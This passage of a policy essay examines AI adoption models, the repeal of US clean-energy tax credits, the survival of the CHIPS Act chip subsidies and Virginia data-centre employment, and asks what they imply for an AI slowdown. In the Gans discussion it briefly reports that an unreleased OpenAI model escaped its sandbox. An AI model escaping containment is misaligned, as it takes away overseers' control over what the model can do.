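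The 60-year figure also depends heavily on the discount rate, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4 per cent. To find the total damage to a sector that is stuck, they divide the initial yearly damage by the gap between the discount rate and the technology's growth rate. That gap is 1.4 percentage points in the slower case and 0.2 points in the faster one, so the total is about 71 times the initial yearly damage in the slower case and 500 times in the faster one.

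Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A different tax for each sector could correct this. If that is too difficult, regulators could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

The model is about the use of AI, while an AI slowdown limits its development. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it, so the results can't be used directly to decide whether a government should limit training. They do suggest that limiting use and limiting development could substitute for each other. When the potential damage is large, slower growth in capabilities would, after an initial period, justify wider use.

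The economist Joshua Gans (2024) reaches different conclusions in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He assumes that people discover harm only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. He calls the alternative "lab learning", where people can discover the harm without putting the technology on the market.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that using AI throughout the economy brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 35 per cent chance that it also does damage of 30 in each period. The expected result is 10 − 10.5 = −0.5 per period, so a government that could learn nothing would refuse to allow it.

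Now suppose that full use in the first period would reveal any harm, and that the government could then withdraw the technology. It would lose 0.5 on average in the first period. In the second, there is a 65 per cent chance that the technology is safe and brings 10, which adds 6.5. The expected total is 6, so the government should allow full use even though it is pessimistic. If it could not withdraw the technology, full use would have an expected total of −1. Trying the technology in half the economy, and extending it if no harm appeared, would still bring 1. With lab learning, the government should wait for the result:

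| How harm comes to light | If use is reversible | If use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt fully: 6 | Adopt in half the economy: 1 |
| A laboratory always finds it | Wait: 6.5 | Wait: 6.5 |
| A laboratory finds it half the time | Wait: 3 | Wait: 3 |

Gans also considers a government that is optimistic enough to allow AI without learning more. If use is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes this government more cautious, whether it would learn in a laboratory or from use. If use is reversible, laboratory learning gives it no reason to delay. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption therefore depends on both irreversibility and a way to learn without wide use.

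Which assumption is more realistic depends on the harm. Gans notes that testing before release works well for drugs and buildings, where test conditions resemble real use. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless at first but have broader effects once many people use it.

Gans's argument is weaker for catastrophic risks, because if the first sign of harm is a catastrophe, there may be no second period in which to apply the lesson. He is mainly concerned with more familiar problems such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyber attacks. Some dangers of frontier AI also appear before release, as when OpenAI's unreleased model escaped its sandbox. A government could reasonably allow wide use of existing systems, to learn about their social effects, while slowing the training of more capable ones.

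Gans treats reversible and irreversible adoption as separate cases, but on Callander's account reversible adoption can become irreversible as the industry grows. The government in the example might allow full use because it expects a total of 6, then find the industry strong enough to prevent withdrawal, which would reduce the expected total to −1. With these numbers, half adoption is better than full adoption unless the government has at least a 38 per cent chance of being able to withdraw the technology later. A smaller trial should also mean that the government faces a weaker industry, which is another reason to start small.

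A government also needs an alternative to switch to if harm appears after the industry has settled on one approach to AI. Gans therefore suggests public funding for approaches that the market neglects. This is another way to buy option value, since the government pays to keep alternatives available even though it may never need most of them.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) builds the option to withdraw into the approval process. The regulator first decides whether to release an algorithm immediately or test it in a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the algorithm to the public or withdraw it. A tax on expected harm would not do as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them expects.

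A limited trial has a political advantage too, because few customers or workers will depend on the algorithm when the regulator makes its final decision. The advantage is smaller for a frontier model, because its developer must pay for chips and training before there is anything to test.

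## US clean-energy subsidies: spread across districts, largely repealed in 2025

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was meant to create self-reinforcing feedback. Congress passed it that August with only Democratic votes, but President Joe Biden's advisers expected the factories, wind farms and solar farms it subsidised to win it defenders in Republican areas too. Conditions were favourable, since the benefits would start to arrive within a few years and few voters would face a direct cost. Yet a Republican Congress repealed much of the act in July 2025. The chip subsidies that Congress also passed in the summer of 2022 were largely kept.

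### Tax credits for Republican districts

The law worked mainly through tax credits, which reduce the tax a company or household owes. As Balkir (2026) explains in *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*, the developer of a wind or solar farm could choose between an investment tax credit and a production tax credit. The investment credit was worth 30 per cent of the project's cost, while the production credit paid 2.75 cents per kilowatt-hour for ten years. Another credit, known as 45X after its place in the tax code, went to manufacturers of batteries, solar panels and wind turbines. Households could claim credits for electric cars and heat pumps.

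Projects earned a bonus if they were in an "energy community", a place that depended on fossil fuels. Under the definition Balkir studies, an area generally qualified if at least 0.17 per cent of its jobs had been in coal, oil or gas in any year since 2010 and its unemployment rate was at or above the national average. The bonus raised the investment credit to 40 per cent of a project's cost and the production credit by a tenth.

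Most of the investment went to Republican areas. *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, an article from the think tank CSIS, puts their share at 85 per cent of investment and 68 per cent of jobs. The 85 per cent figure probably comes from the business group E2's tally of company announcements. According to Truthout, about a third of the entries in that tally lacked details of money or jobs. Brookings used a broader category that included chip factories and found that counties Donald Trump won in 2024 had received over 73 per cent of announced investment since 2021, although they produce only 37 per cent of national output.

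In December 2024, Biden predicted that his successor would struggle to undo these investments and challenged reporters to show him conservative Republicans who would take factories away from their own states. In an Oxford policy brief, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?*, Mihan and Fankhauser (2025) tried to identify the Republicans who would resist. They scored House members on clean-energy investment in their districts, the competitiveness of their seats, and their environmental voting records, and named 32 possible opponents of a large-scale repeal. Of these, 14 had signed an August 2024 letter defending the credits. Mihan and Fankhauser argued that the Republican majority was so small that even a few opponents could block a large-scale repeal, but warned that party leaders might pressure the signatories into voting for it.

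### The vote

Republicans put the repeal into Trump's main budget bill, along with tax cuts and cuts to Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Senate passed it 51–50, and the House gave its final approval on 3 July 2025 by 218 votes to 214, as Jansen reported in USA Today. Only two House Republicans voted against the bill, and if two more had done so, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed.

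Of the 32 Republicans in the Oxford brief, 31 voted for the bill. The exception was Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, whose district had no recorded clean-energy investment. He cited the Medicaid cuts as his reason, according to Fox 5 DC's *'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The New Republic found that every signatory of the August letter who was still in Congress supported the bill. Olorunnipa reported in *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it* that Republicans represented 17 of the 20 districts where the 45X credit was expected to bring the most investment, and that all 17 supported the bill.

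The brief's data help explain this. Of the 25 House Republicans with the most clean-energy investment in their districts, only two had signed the letter, and 23 held seats that analysts rated solidly Republican. A member in such a seat is unlikely to lose to a Democrat but could lose a Republican primary to a challenger backed by Trump.

### Which credits survived

The law ended the credits for buyers of electric cars and other energy-saving products. Wind and solar farms lost theirs unless they began construction by mid-2026 or entered service by the end of 2027. Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects kept theirs for several more years.

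Local investment probably didn't decide which credits survived, because wind and solar fared poorly even though several Republican states have plenty of both. Alexander Gazmararian, a political scientist interviewed in Heatmap's *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed*, says the surviving technologies already had more support in both parties. CSIS suggests that legislators cross party lines more easily when an issue divides the usual interest groups, as nuclear power divides supporters of clean energy. Trump had also campaigned against wind and solar. These explanations are hard to separate with so few credits to compare, but none depends on how much companies had invested.

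Investment helps explain how the repeal worked. Heatmap's Robinson Meyer argues that Congress set the deadlines to spare projects that companies had already decided to build. Republicans also dropped a proposed tax on some wind and solar projects hours before the Senate vote. In line with Coate and Morris's model, Congress reduced resistance by protecting the companies that had already invested and so had the most to lose. But the protection was far from complete. E2 estimated that the bill had halted or endangered many of about 400 large projects, which together represented $132 billion of investment.

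Governments could do the same in an AI slowdown by exempting data centres already under construction. That would divide companies that had started building from those that only planned to. It would also give every company a reason to start building before the deadline, so the slowdown might begin with a construction boom.

### Who got the credit

Biden's strategy relied partly on credit attribution, meaning voters' judgement of which politician or party is responsible for a local benefit. In *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) tested this with three national surveys of 5,026 people in 2024. They asked respondents whether they had seen a new clean-energy project in their community and, in two of the surveys, who was responsible for such investment in their state. They used postcodes to calculate how far each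 respondent lived from the nearest project, because self-reported distance would have been unreliable.

The researchers then compared people in the same state. Those in the fifth of the sample nearest to a project were 6.3 percentage points more likely than those in the farthest fifth to have noticed a new factory, and 6.6 points more likely to have noticed a wind or solar project. They were no more likely to say that Biden was responsible. The surveys were too small to detect a slight effect, but the researchers could rule out one larger than about 7 points. The results were similar when they looked only at factories already in operation.

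Across the country, 41 per cent of respondents held Biden highly responsible for the investment, while 49 per cent held their governor highly responsible. Partisanship explains only part of the gap. According to DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*, 55 per cent of Democrats credited their governor and 53 per cent credited Biden, compared with 46 and 31 per cent of Republicans. The question asked about investment in "your state", which may have helped governors.

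Gazmararian and colleagues also collected public statements about 327 manufacturing projects. Governors commented on about two-thirds of them and the Biden administration on about half, mostly soon after the law passed. Companies most often thanked governors and local officials. Republican governors commented on 59 per cent of the projects in their states but never credited Biden. Even Biden's officials mentioned his 2021 infrastructure law, which had some Republican support, more often than the Inflation Reduction Act. The researchers suggest these officials may have feared turning local projects into partisan symbols.

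When Gazmararian visited the site of a new battery plant in Weirton, West Virginia, nobody he met knew that the law had played a part. When he asked a local politician who was responsible for the plant, the politician jokingly named Babydog, the governor's dog, which had its own seat at ribbon-cuttings. The governor could claim some credit, because the state had also offered incentives.

### The 2024 election

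Several studies have tested whether the investment won votes for Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic presidential candidate. Companies don't choose sites at random, and the studies use different methods to account for this.

*Unrequited Love* studies the energy-community bonus using a regression discontinuity design, as Freitas-Groff did for referendums, but with two eligibility cut-offs instead of one. *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* matches counties where companies had announced low-carbon projects with similar counties where they had not, and compares their changes in vote. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (Miao, Finnegan and Andersson, 2026) makes a similar comparison but reweights the counties without investment to resemble those with it, and also covers elections for Congress and governor.

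In *Industrial Policy Projects Boosted Harris and Hurt Trump in the 2024 Election*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, counts projects under the infrastructure, chip and climate laws together and adjusts for each county's past votes and population. *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment* (Pike 2025) covers only projects under construction or in operation.

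| Study | What it measures | Effect on the Democratic vote |
|---|---|---|
| *Unrequited Love* | Eligibility for the energy-community bonus | −0.39 points (95% interval: −0.78 to −0.02) |
| *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* | Announced low-carbon projects | +0.15 points (−0.10 to +0.41), not significant |
| Miao and colleagues | Private investment due to the law | No consistent reward or punishment |
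| Center for American Progress | Announced projects under three laws | +0.028 points per project |
| Pike | Projects being built or operating | None overall; +2 to 3 points in some counties |

The average effect was evidently tiny, whatever its direction. The median county in the Center for American Progress data had four projects, which implies a gain for Harris of 0.11 points, or about one voter in 900. The negative estimate in *Unrequited Love* is barely distinguishable from zero. It also measures the effect of a bonus on top of credits available everywhere, so it doesn't capture the effect of the whole law.

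Pike found an average effect of zero across all counties, but counties that had faced import competition and also had industries with high carbon emissions moved towards the Democrats. Voters there may have valued a new factory more because they had already lost others and feared losing the rest. In Michigan, the effect faded with distance from the site, even within the same county. These findings come from one unpublished study.

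Balkir's results are the best evidence that the law changed minds. He compared energy communities with other places that had enough fossil-fuel jobs to qualify but lower unemployment. The energy communities ended up with 33 per cent more renewable capacity, or 11 per cent more when projects planned before the law are excluded. In a large annual survey, support for requiring states to use a minimum amount of renewable energy rose by 5 percentage points more in energy communities than in the comparison areas, and by 10.5 points more among Republicans.

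This is consistent with the voting studies, because a Republican can come to like wind farms without crediting Biden for them or voting for Harris. Support for limits on carbon emissions did not rise, so attitudes seem to have changed more towards the local industry than towards the climate. The equivalent for AI would be a town that came to like its data centre but had no opinion on how fast companies should train new models.

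### Inside two battery plants

The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, by the political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd, also found no effect of new clean-energy factories on the presidential vote. To find out why, Bergquist and Shepherd interviewed people near two battery plants that Ford was building, one of them with a Korean partner. The Michigan plant was supposed to create 1,700 jobs and the Kentucky plant 5,000, or one for every 22 people in its county.

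Almost everyone interviewed valued the jobs, but few thought the plants depended on federal policy. Local leaders gave more credit to the state governments, which had helped pay for land and infrastructure. They also assumed that Ford had already spent too much to pull back, so they saw little reason to defend the federal credits. But in December 2025, Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers. Beneficiaries may do less to defend a policy if they believe sunk costs make their own project safe without it.

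Leaders of the construction and electrical unions understood the federal role much better, and their members turned up at public meetings to support the Michigan plant. But few union members lived in the farming area around it, and most of the future factory workers hadn't yet been hired or moved there, while opponents already lived nearby. In August 2024, three challengers who campaigned against the plant won seats on the board of Marshall Township, Michigan. In Kentucky, the state had bought the site long before and the surrounding area had no local government, so opponents had no local decision to fight, and the plant played no visible part in elections.

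Data centres have a similar problem with timing. Construction affects the neighbours before the permanent staff arrive, and many builders leave for another site when they finish. Opposition may therefore be strongest while a local council can still refuse permission.

### Why the investment did not protect the law

The clean-energy subsidies were easier to repeal partly because voters often didn't connect the benefits with the law. Tax credits reach voters indirectly, through companies, and The New Republic cites a Yale survey in which only 35 per cent of voters had heard "a lot" or "some" about the law. Barack Obama's health law survived a repeal attempt in 2017 partly because people knew that it stopped insurers from rejecting them over existing illnesses. Republicans who voted to cut the clean-energy credits faced much less public anger.

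Voters would find it even harder to credit a politician for AI investment, because most of it is not a response to subsidies. But they could still blame someone for closing a data centre, and Gazmararian and colleagues suggest that cancelled projects may mobilise people more effectively than new ones. An AI slowdown that took away services people already used would resemble the attack on the health law, while one that only limited the training of new models would be closer to the clean-energy repeal.

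Many of the law's defenders argue that it had too little time. The Center for American Progress notes that thousands of projects had not begun by the 2024 election. Bergquist and Shepherd disagree, at least about the two plants they studied. Both states had been trying to attract carmakers to the sites for decades, and Ford announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the law existed. Passing the law a year earlier would probably not have put workers in the plants much sooner. Balkir's survey results also suggest that opinion can change within a year or two.

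A related explanation is that companies had announced far more than they had built. According to the Roosevelt Institute, announced clean-energy investment had reached $695 billion by the end of 2024, while investment in factories under construction was almost $60 billion in 2023. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large. A company that has only announced a factory can often cancel it cheaply, and it has no factory workers to lobby Congress. This explains the weak lobbying better than the lack of credit for Biden, since people living near working factories didn't credit him either.

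AI companies have already turned much more of their plans into physical assets than the clean-energy industry had. Heatmap puts total US clean-energy investment since the law passed at $819 billion by March 2026. Four technology companies expect to spend almost as much on capital projects in 2026 alone, though some of that is abroad and not all of it is for AI. AI companies would therefore have more to defend than the clean-energy industry did. But their plans for later years are still mostly promises, so a government that wanted to limit future growth would face less resistance than the announced totals suggest.

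Party loyalty best explains the vote itself. Bharat Ramamurti, who helped design Biden's industrial policy, told Olorunnipa that he had probably underestimated how far legislators would put ideology ahead of their constituents and local businesses. After Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, criticised the bill, Trump attacked him publicly and Tillis announced that he would not seek re-election. Energy was also a minor issue in a bill that contained most of the president's domestic programme. It was "an afterthought" in the House debate in May, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*.

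Local interests mattered more in a 2023 vote on whether to restore tariffs on some imported solar panels. CSIS reports that 12 Democrats and 8 Republicans broke with their parties. Each solar factory in a district more than doubled the likelihood that its Democratic representative would vote for the tariffs, which would protect the factory from foreign competition. This was a separate vote on a narrow question, so members could help a local employer without endangering the rest of their party's agenda.

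Companies understood the effects of the 2025 bill much better than voters did, and some lobbied hard. Gazmararian says carmakers fought harder for the 45X manufacturing credit than for the credit that helped customers buy electric cars. But he thinks companies need voters too, because a legislator who expects no constituents to notice has little reason to defy the party on a company's behalf.

Whether Congress votes on an AI slowdown as a separate bill or as part of a budget bill could therefore matter as much as where the data centres are. Members from districts with large AI investments could vote against a separate bill without doing their party much harm. If a president popular with the governing party put the slowdown into a budget bill, many of the same members would probably vote for it. A president who opposed AI regulation could also use a budget bill to repeal a safety law, even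 if the law had created jobs for auditors in those members' districts.

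## US chip subsidies: where the money went and who defends it

The budget law that ended many clean-energy credits in July 2025 also increased the tax credit for building chip factories. Congress created that credit in the CHIPS and Science Act, which Joe Biden signed on 9 August 2022, a week before he signed the Inflation Reduction Act. Donald Trump asked Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act in March 2025, but four months later he signed the increase. Comparing the CHIPS Act with the Inflation Reduction Act can help show what protects a subsidy.

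### Grants, loans and a tax credit

The US share of the world's chip-making capacity fell from about 37 per cent in 1990 to 10 per cent in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), Congress gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to help companies build or expand chip factories, known as fabs. The department could use up to $6 billion of this to support loans and loan guarantees. Another $11 billion was for research.

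The tax credit originally covered 25 per cent of the cost of building and equipping a fab, and companies could claim it with or without a grant. It can be worth more than the grants. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC planned to invest over $65 billion in Arizona. If all of that qualified, a 25 per cent credit would be worth about $16 billion, while TSMC's grants come to $6.6 billion.

The Commerce Department pays grants only after a company reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing a building or installing equipment, so companies must spend their own money first. The median award covers 14 per cent of a project's expected cost, according to *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. A company with a half-built fab therefore has a large sunk investment and a payment still to come, which gives it a strong reason to defend the programme.

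### Four companies and three states

By July 2025, the department had awarded 19 companies $30.9 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans. Four companies received 84 per cent of the total. The table combines GAO's figures for the six largest awards with the investment plans in NIST's *The CHIPS Program Office Vision for Success*, a summary by the agency that runs the programme. The plans cover different periods, and Micron's extends over two decades.

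| Company | Grants and loans | Share of total | Sites | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $11.6 billion | 31.7% | Arizona | over $65 billion |
| Intel | $7.9 billion | 21.6% | Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio, Oregon | nearly $90 billion |
| Micron | $6.4 billion | 17.7% | New York, Idaho, Virginia | about $125 billion |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | 13.0% | Texas | over $37 billion |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion | 4.4% | Texas, Utah | over $18 billion |
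| GlobalFoundries | $1.6 billion | 4.4% | New York, Vermont | about $13 billion |

The projects are in 19 states, but Arizona, New York and Texas have nearly three-quarters of the money. Arizona has about $15.8 billion. New York is safely Democratic, Texas usually votes Republican and Arizona is competitive, so each party has a reason to protect the programme.

Smaller awards went to suppliers, including a maker of ultra-pure silicon in Michigan and a vacuum-pump factory in western New York. Thirteen companies also received a total of $296 million for training, some of which they planned to run with local colleges and non-profit groups.

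The research money was meant to reach many more organisations. The department awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a non-profit set up to run a national chip research centre, and 200 companies and universities joined. Another research institute signed up more than 100 members, and Arizona State University won $100 million to develop new ways of packaging chips.

### Jobs and what they cost

In 2021, the chip industry's trade association forecast that federal support would create 42,000 chip-making jobs. Researchers at the Peterson Institute, a think tank, later forecast 43,000 permanent jobs and 93,000 construction jobs. They put the public cost at about $185,000 per job per year, twice the industry's average salary, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *CHIPs act to ramp up U.S. semiconductor production*.

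The early results are well below those forecasts. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) compares 149 counties that already had chip plants with counties that had other high-tech industries. It also compares the 83 counties with fabs to counties whose chip facilities did no fabrication. The act added about 110 chip-making jobs per county by the first comparison and 180 by the second, which implies 15,000 to 16,000 jobs nationally. It also added 136 and 203 construction jobs per county, respectively. The national figure is rough because it assumes the act had little effect on employment in the comparison counties.

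Chip companies began hiring around June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the law. TSMC had already broken ground on its first Arizona fab that April, and it later received $2.9 billion for the project. Some of these companies therefore had a stake in the subsidy before the final law passed.

Averages across counties don't show what happens around the largest projects. In *Where the CHIPS Fall*, Wu and Liu studied Maricopa County in Arizona, where TSMC and Intel have committed about $300 billion through the 2030s. They compared employment there with a weighted average of similar counties. From spring 2021 to the end of 2025, Maricopa averaged about 9,700 more construction jobs than the comparison and 7,100 more jobs at suppliers, mostly in wholesale trade and technical services. Chip-making jobs showed no measurable net change, because Intel was cutting staff while TSMC hired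 more than 3,000 people.

By 2025, the total gain had reached 26,500 jobs. Wu and Liu put the cost at about $550,000 per job in grants, or close to $1 million with tax credits. Studies of earlier stimulus programmes found costs of $22,000 to $125,000 per job. The grants that GAO lists for the TSMC and Intel plants in the county total about $10.5 billion. Counting only those grants gives a cost nearer $400,000 per job, still far above the range for earlier programmes. The cost per job should fall as more fabs open, but it will probably stay high because chip-making needs six times as much capital per worker as the manufacturing average.

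Of the sources of industry power Callander describes, chipmakers have money and useful locations but few workers. Construction workers have a stake only until the fabs are finished. Voters in general are also unlikely to defend the programme. The Center for American Progress did not study chip projects separately, but it found that factories of all kinds won Kamala Harris even fewer votes than roads and other infrastructure.

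### From a call for repeal to a larger credit

On 4 March 2025, Trump told Congress to get rid of the chip law and use the remaining money to reduce debt. He argued that tariffs would do more to make companies build in the United States. At the end of the month he created an office in the Commerce Department to run the programme and negotiate better deals than Biden's officials had. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told senators that grants should cover 4 per cent or less of a project's value. Only two of the 40 projects had grants worth 5 per cent or less.

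TSMC and Micron got below 4 per cent by promising to invest more, and Micron's award rose by $275 million. No company has publicly said it will accept a smaller grant to reach the target. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no factory award that the government had publicly withdrawn or reduced.

Congress ignored the call for repeal and raised the tax credit from 25 to 35 per cent. For a fab with $10 billion of qualifying costs, the increase is worth $1 billion, which is more than most companies in the programme received in grants. The higher rate also helps companies that never won a grant.

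Companies that were still negotiating did worse. Twelve had signed preliminary agreements, most of them in Biden's last months, but had no final award by June 2026. By mid-July only two, Bosch and Powerex, had received one. The other ten included the chipmaker Wolfspeed, whose agreement was for up to $750 million.

The research programme fared worst. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress had provided. In August 2025 the department told Natcast that it had been created unlawfully and that this made its contract void. Natcast laid off all its staff the next month. In December the department ended the other research institute's contract, and the institute then laid off over two-thirds of its employees. GAO found that officials had no detailed plan for meeting the law's research requirements in another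 way.

Officials began awarding the research money to individual companies instead. By June 2026 they had awarded $900 million to three companies, all of which agreed to give the government shares. Nine preliminary awards for quantum computing, worth about $2 billion, would also give the government shares.

### The government buys into Intel

Intel's award became the best-known example of this approach. The company had won $7.9 billion in November 2024 for six projects in four states, and about $3.2 billion more from Secure Enclave, a programme that funds chips for the military. In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to take a 9.9 per cent stake in Intel in exchange for releasing the $8.9 billion the company had not yet received. Chen writes in *The Big AI State* that the government paid $20.47 a share for 433.3 million shares. It holds some of them in escrow until Intel receives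 the Secure Enclave money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise*.

In return, Intel no longer had to meet the remaining milestones. Its projects would count as complete once it had spent $7.9 billion on eligible costs, and the Commerce Department found that it had already done so. Intel had received its full award by April 2026, although it doesn't expect to open its new Ohio fab until 2030. In July 2025, it said it might cancel the fab if it couldn't find more customers. The government can no longer threaten to withhold payment, which was its main way of getting that fab built.

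On 15 July 2026, GAO valued the government's stake in Intel at about $44.6 billion, five times what the government had paid. The government can buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to discourage such a sale.

Politicians in both parties called such shareholdings socialist, but undoing this one would now mean selling a profitable asset. The federal government also has a financial interest in demand for chips, because an AI slowdown that reduced this demand could lower the value of its shares. The stake is small relative to the federal budget, but a president who had boasted of the profit might not want to be blamed for losing it.

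By April 2026, Intel had received 60 per cent of the $13.1 billion the department had paid in factory grants. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion of their roughly $23 billion, and some of their milestones run to 2033. They therefore have more reason than Intel to defend the remaining grants.

### Why the factories kept their subsidies

The different parts of the programme met different fates under the same president, which helps in judging the possible explanations:

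| Part of the programme | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Final factory awards from the Biden years | None publicly withdrawn or reduced, though many had new terms |
| Preliminary factory agreements | 2 of 12 companies had final awards |
| Tax credit | Raised from 25 to 35 per cent |
| Research awards | $7.8 billion cancelled |

The chip law differs most clearly from the clean-energy law, which passed with only Democratic votes, in having support from both parties. The Senate passed the chip law by 64 votes to 33 and the House by 243 to 187. Nineteen Republican senators, including their leader, Mitch McConnell, had voted for the 2021 version. Republicans could therefore keep the subsidies without defending a purely Democratic policy. Many members of both parties also saw chips as a matter of national security, because the armed forces need them and most production is in East Asia. These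 explanations fit the larger tax credit well, but they don't show why the research awards, which came from the same law and had similar aims, did so badly.

Signed contracts may explain why companies with final awards did better than those with preliminary agreements. But a contract didn't protect Natcast, whose contract the administration claimed was legally defective, or the other institute, whose contract it ended simply because the work no longer matched its priorities. The tax credit survived without any contracts, even though Congress could have reduced it for future projects.

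A company that has put billions of its own money into a fab can promise the president a bigger investment, as TSMC and Micron did. The research bodies lacked this advantage, because a new institute has mostly plans, along with staff and members who each have only a small stake in its survival. This fits Coate and Morris's prediction that policies last longer where they have attracted more sunk investment. Awards were also concentrated in a few companies, which probably made lobbying easier.

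The administration's wish to control the money best explains what happened after Trump called for repeal. Repeal would have ended the spending, but keeping the programme let officials demand larger investments, acquire shares and choose new recipients. Some of the new factory awards of 2025 and 2026 went to producers of minerals and magnets, and several of those companies gave the government shares. The wish for control doesn't explain the larger tax credit, because companies that meet the rules can claim it without making a deal.

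A president who dislikes a subsidy may therefore keep it and change its purpose. The same could happen to public money for AI safety. A testing institute without large facilities or a wealthy private partner would be in much the same position as Natcast, even if Congress had required its work.

The chip subsidies also have an end date. The act provided money for factories only through fiscal 2026, which ended in September. Under the law as it stood in July 2026, the tax credit is open only to projects that start construction before the end of December. An expiry date is harder for a subsidy's defenders to overcome than a repeal bill, because the subsidy ends if Congress does nothing.

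### What chipmakers would defend

In October 2025, OpenAI urged the White House to work with Congress to extend the tax credit to AI data centres, arguing that this would speed up construction and make it cheaper to raise money. If Congress agreed, chipmakers and AI developers would have the same subsidy to protect. But the request was about money, so it doesn't show how either group would lobby on AI safety rules.

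Some recipients of the subsidies have a commercial interest in AI. About 59 per cent of the factory award money went to projects for the most advanced logic chips, which process data, and 20 per cent to advanced memory. AI systems need both, although phones and ordinary computers use them too. TSMC reportedly brought forward production at its second Arizona factory from 2028 to 2027, and an executive attributed this to demand from AI customers. SK hynix has an award for a plant in Indiana that will package memory for AI.

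A rule requiring developers to test models before release would cost these companies little, because developers would still buy chips. A cap on total computing power would limit how many chips the companies could sell. TSMC, SK hynix and Micron would have the most to lose, while Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries would lose less because they mainly make older types of chip for cars, industry and defence.

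Some chip buyers might even gain from a cap. TSMC reportedly plans to make fewer older chips because demand for advanced ones is growing, and other large manufacturers have signalled similar cuts. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers still need older chips. If a cap led chipmakers to keep more of their capacity for making older chips, these buyers would have a commercial reason to support it.

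## Virginia's data centres: jobs, tax revenue and who depends on them

Data centres, like chip factories, are expensive to build but need few people to run them. Northern Virginia, near Washington, DC, has 13 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, more than any other market, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates state programmes for Virginia's legislature. Since 2010, qualifying data-centre operators anywhere in the state have paid no sales tax on servers and cooling equipment. In 2026, an attempt to end that exemption held up the state budget for months and showed who would defend the industry.

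### Building jobs and running jobs

JLARC estimated that data centres supported 74,000 jobs a year in fiscal 2021–23, just over 1 per cent of employment in Virginia. Building and equipping them accounted for 59,000 of these jobs, and running them for 15,000.

A typical 250,000-square-foot data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. Once open, it has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors such as electricians and security guards. Some warehouses employ nearly eight times as many people in the same space. If the construction workforce averages half its peak over 15 months, construction takes about 940 person-years of work, which is as much as the 50 workers in the finished building would do in almost 19 years.

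Construction jobs on any one site are temporary, but many workers move straight to another data centre in Virginia. Their employment is steady as long as companies keep starting new buildings.

### Why the job figures differ

Direct jobs are those at a data centre or on its construction site. Indirect jobs are at suppliers, such as a company that makes cooling equipment. Induced jobs exist because all these workers spend their wages, for instance in restaurants. Companies can report their direct jobs, but researchers have to estimate the others with a model of what each industry buys from the rest of the economy.

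Estimates for Virginia range from 1,610 to 112,000 jobs. The lowest comes from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), and the highest from *Northern Virginia Technology Council Urges Removal of Data Center Tax Repeal* (2026), by the trade group NVTC. JLARC's November 2026 review, described in Heckt's *JLARC*, looked only for jobs that the tax exemption had created.

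| Jobs | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,610 | New jobs that operators reported for fiscal 2025 | Virginia Department of Taxation |
| 9,395 | All jobs that operators reported for fiscal 2025 | Virginia Department of Taxation |
| 18,130 | Net effect of the exemption, fiscal 2021–25 | Heckt |
| 31,502 | The 9,395 jobs plus an estimated 22,107 elsewhere | Virginia Department of Taxation |
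| 74,000 | Direct, indirect and induced jobs, including construction, fiscal 2021–23 | JLARC |
| 112,000 | Direct, indirect and induced jobs, including construction, 2025 | NVTC |

The trade group's figure isn't necessarily inflated, because annual investment roughly doubled between fiscal 2023 and 2025. But an official who used it to promise a town tens of thousands of permanent jobs would be badly wrong. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a George Mason University briefing, calls jobs the most misused number in the debate and faults both sides.

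Estimates of the jobs multiplier, the number of further jobs for each direct one, vary widely. JLARC's estimates imply about 2.4 further jobs for each direct job in running a data centre. The industry campaign page *Beyond Data Centers* cites one study that found 3.5 and another that found 6.5, though the second also counted the effects of capital spending. In Oregon, *Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee*, by two state officials (Albertine and Held, 2026), puts the indirect contribution at only 1.7 to 2 times the direct one.

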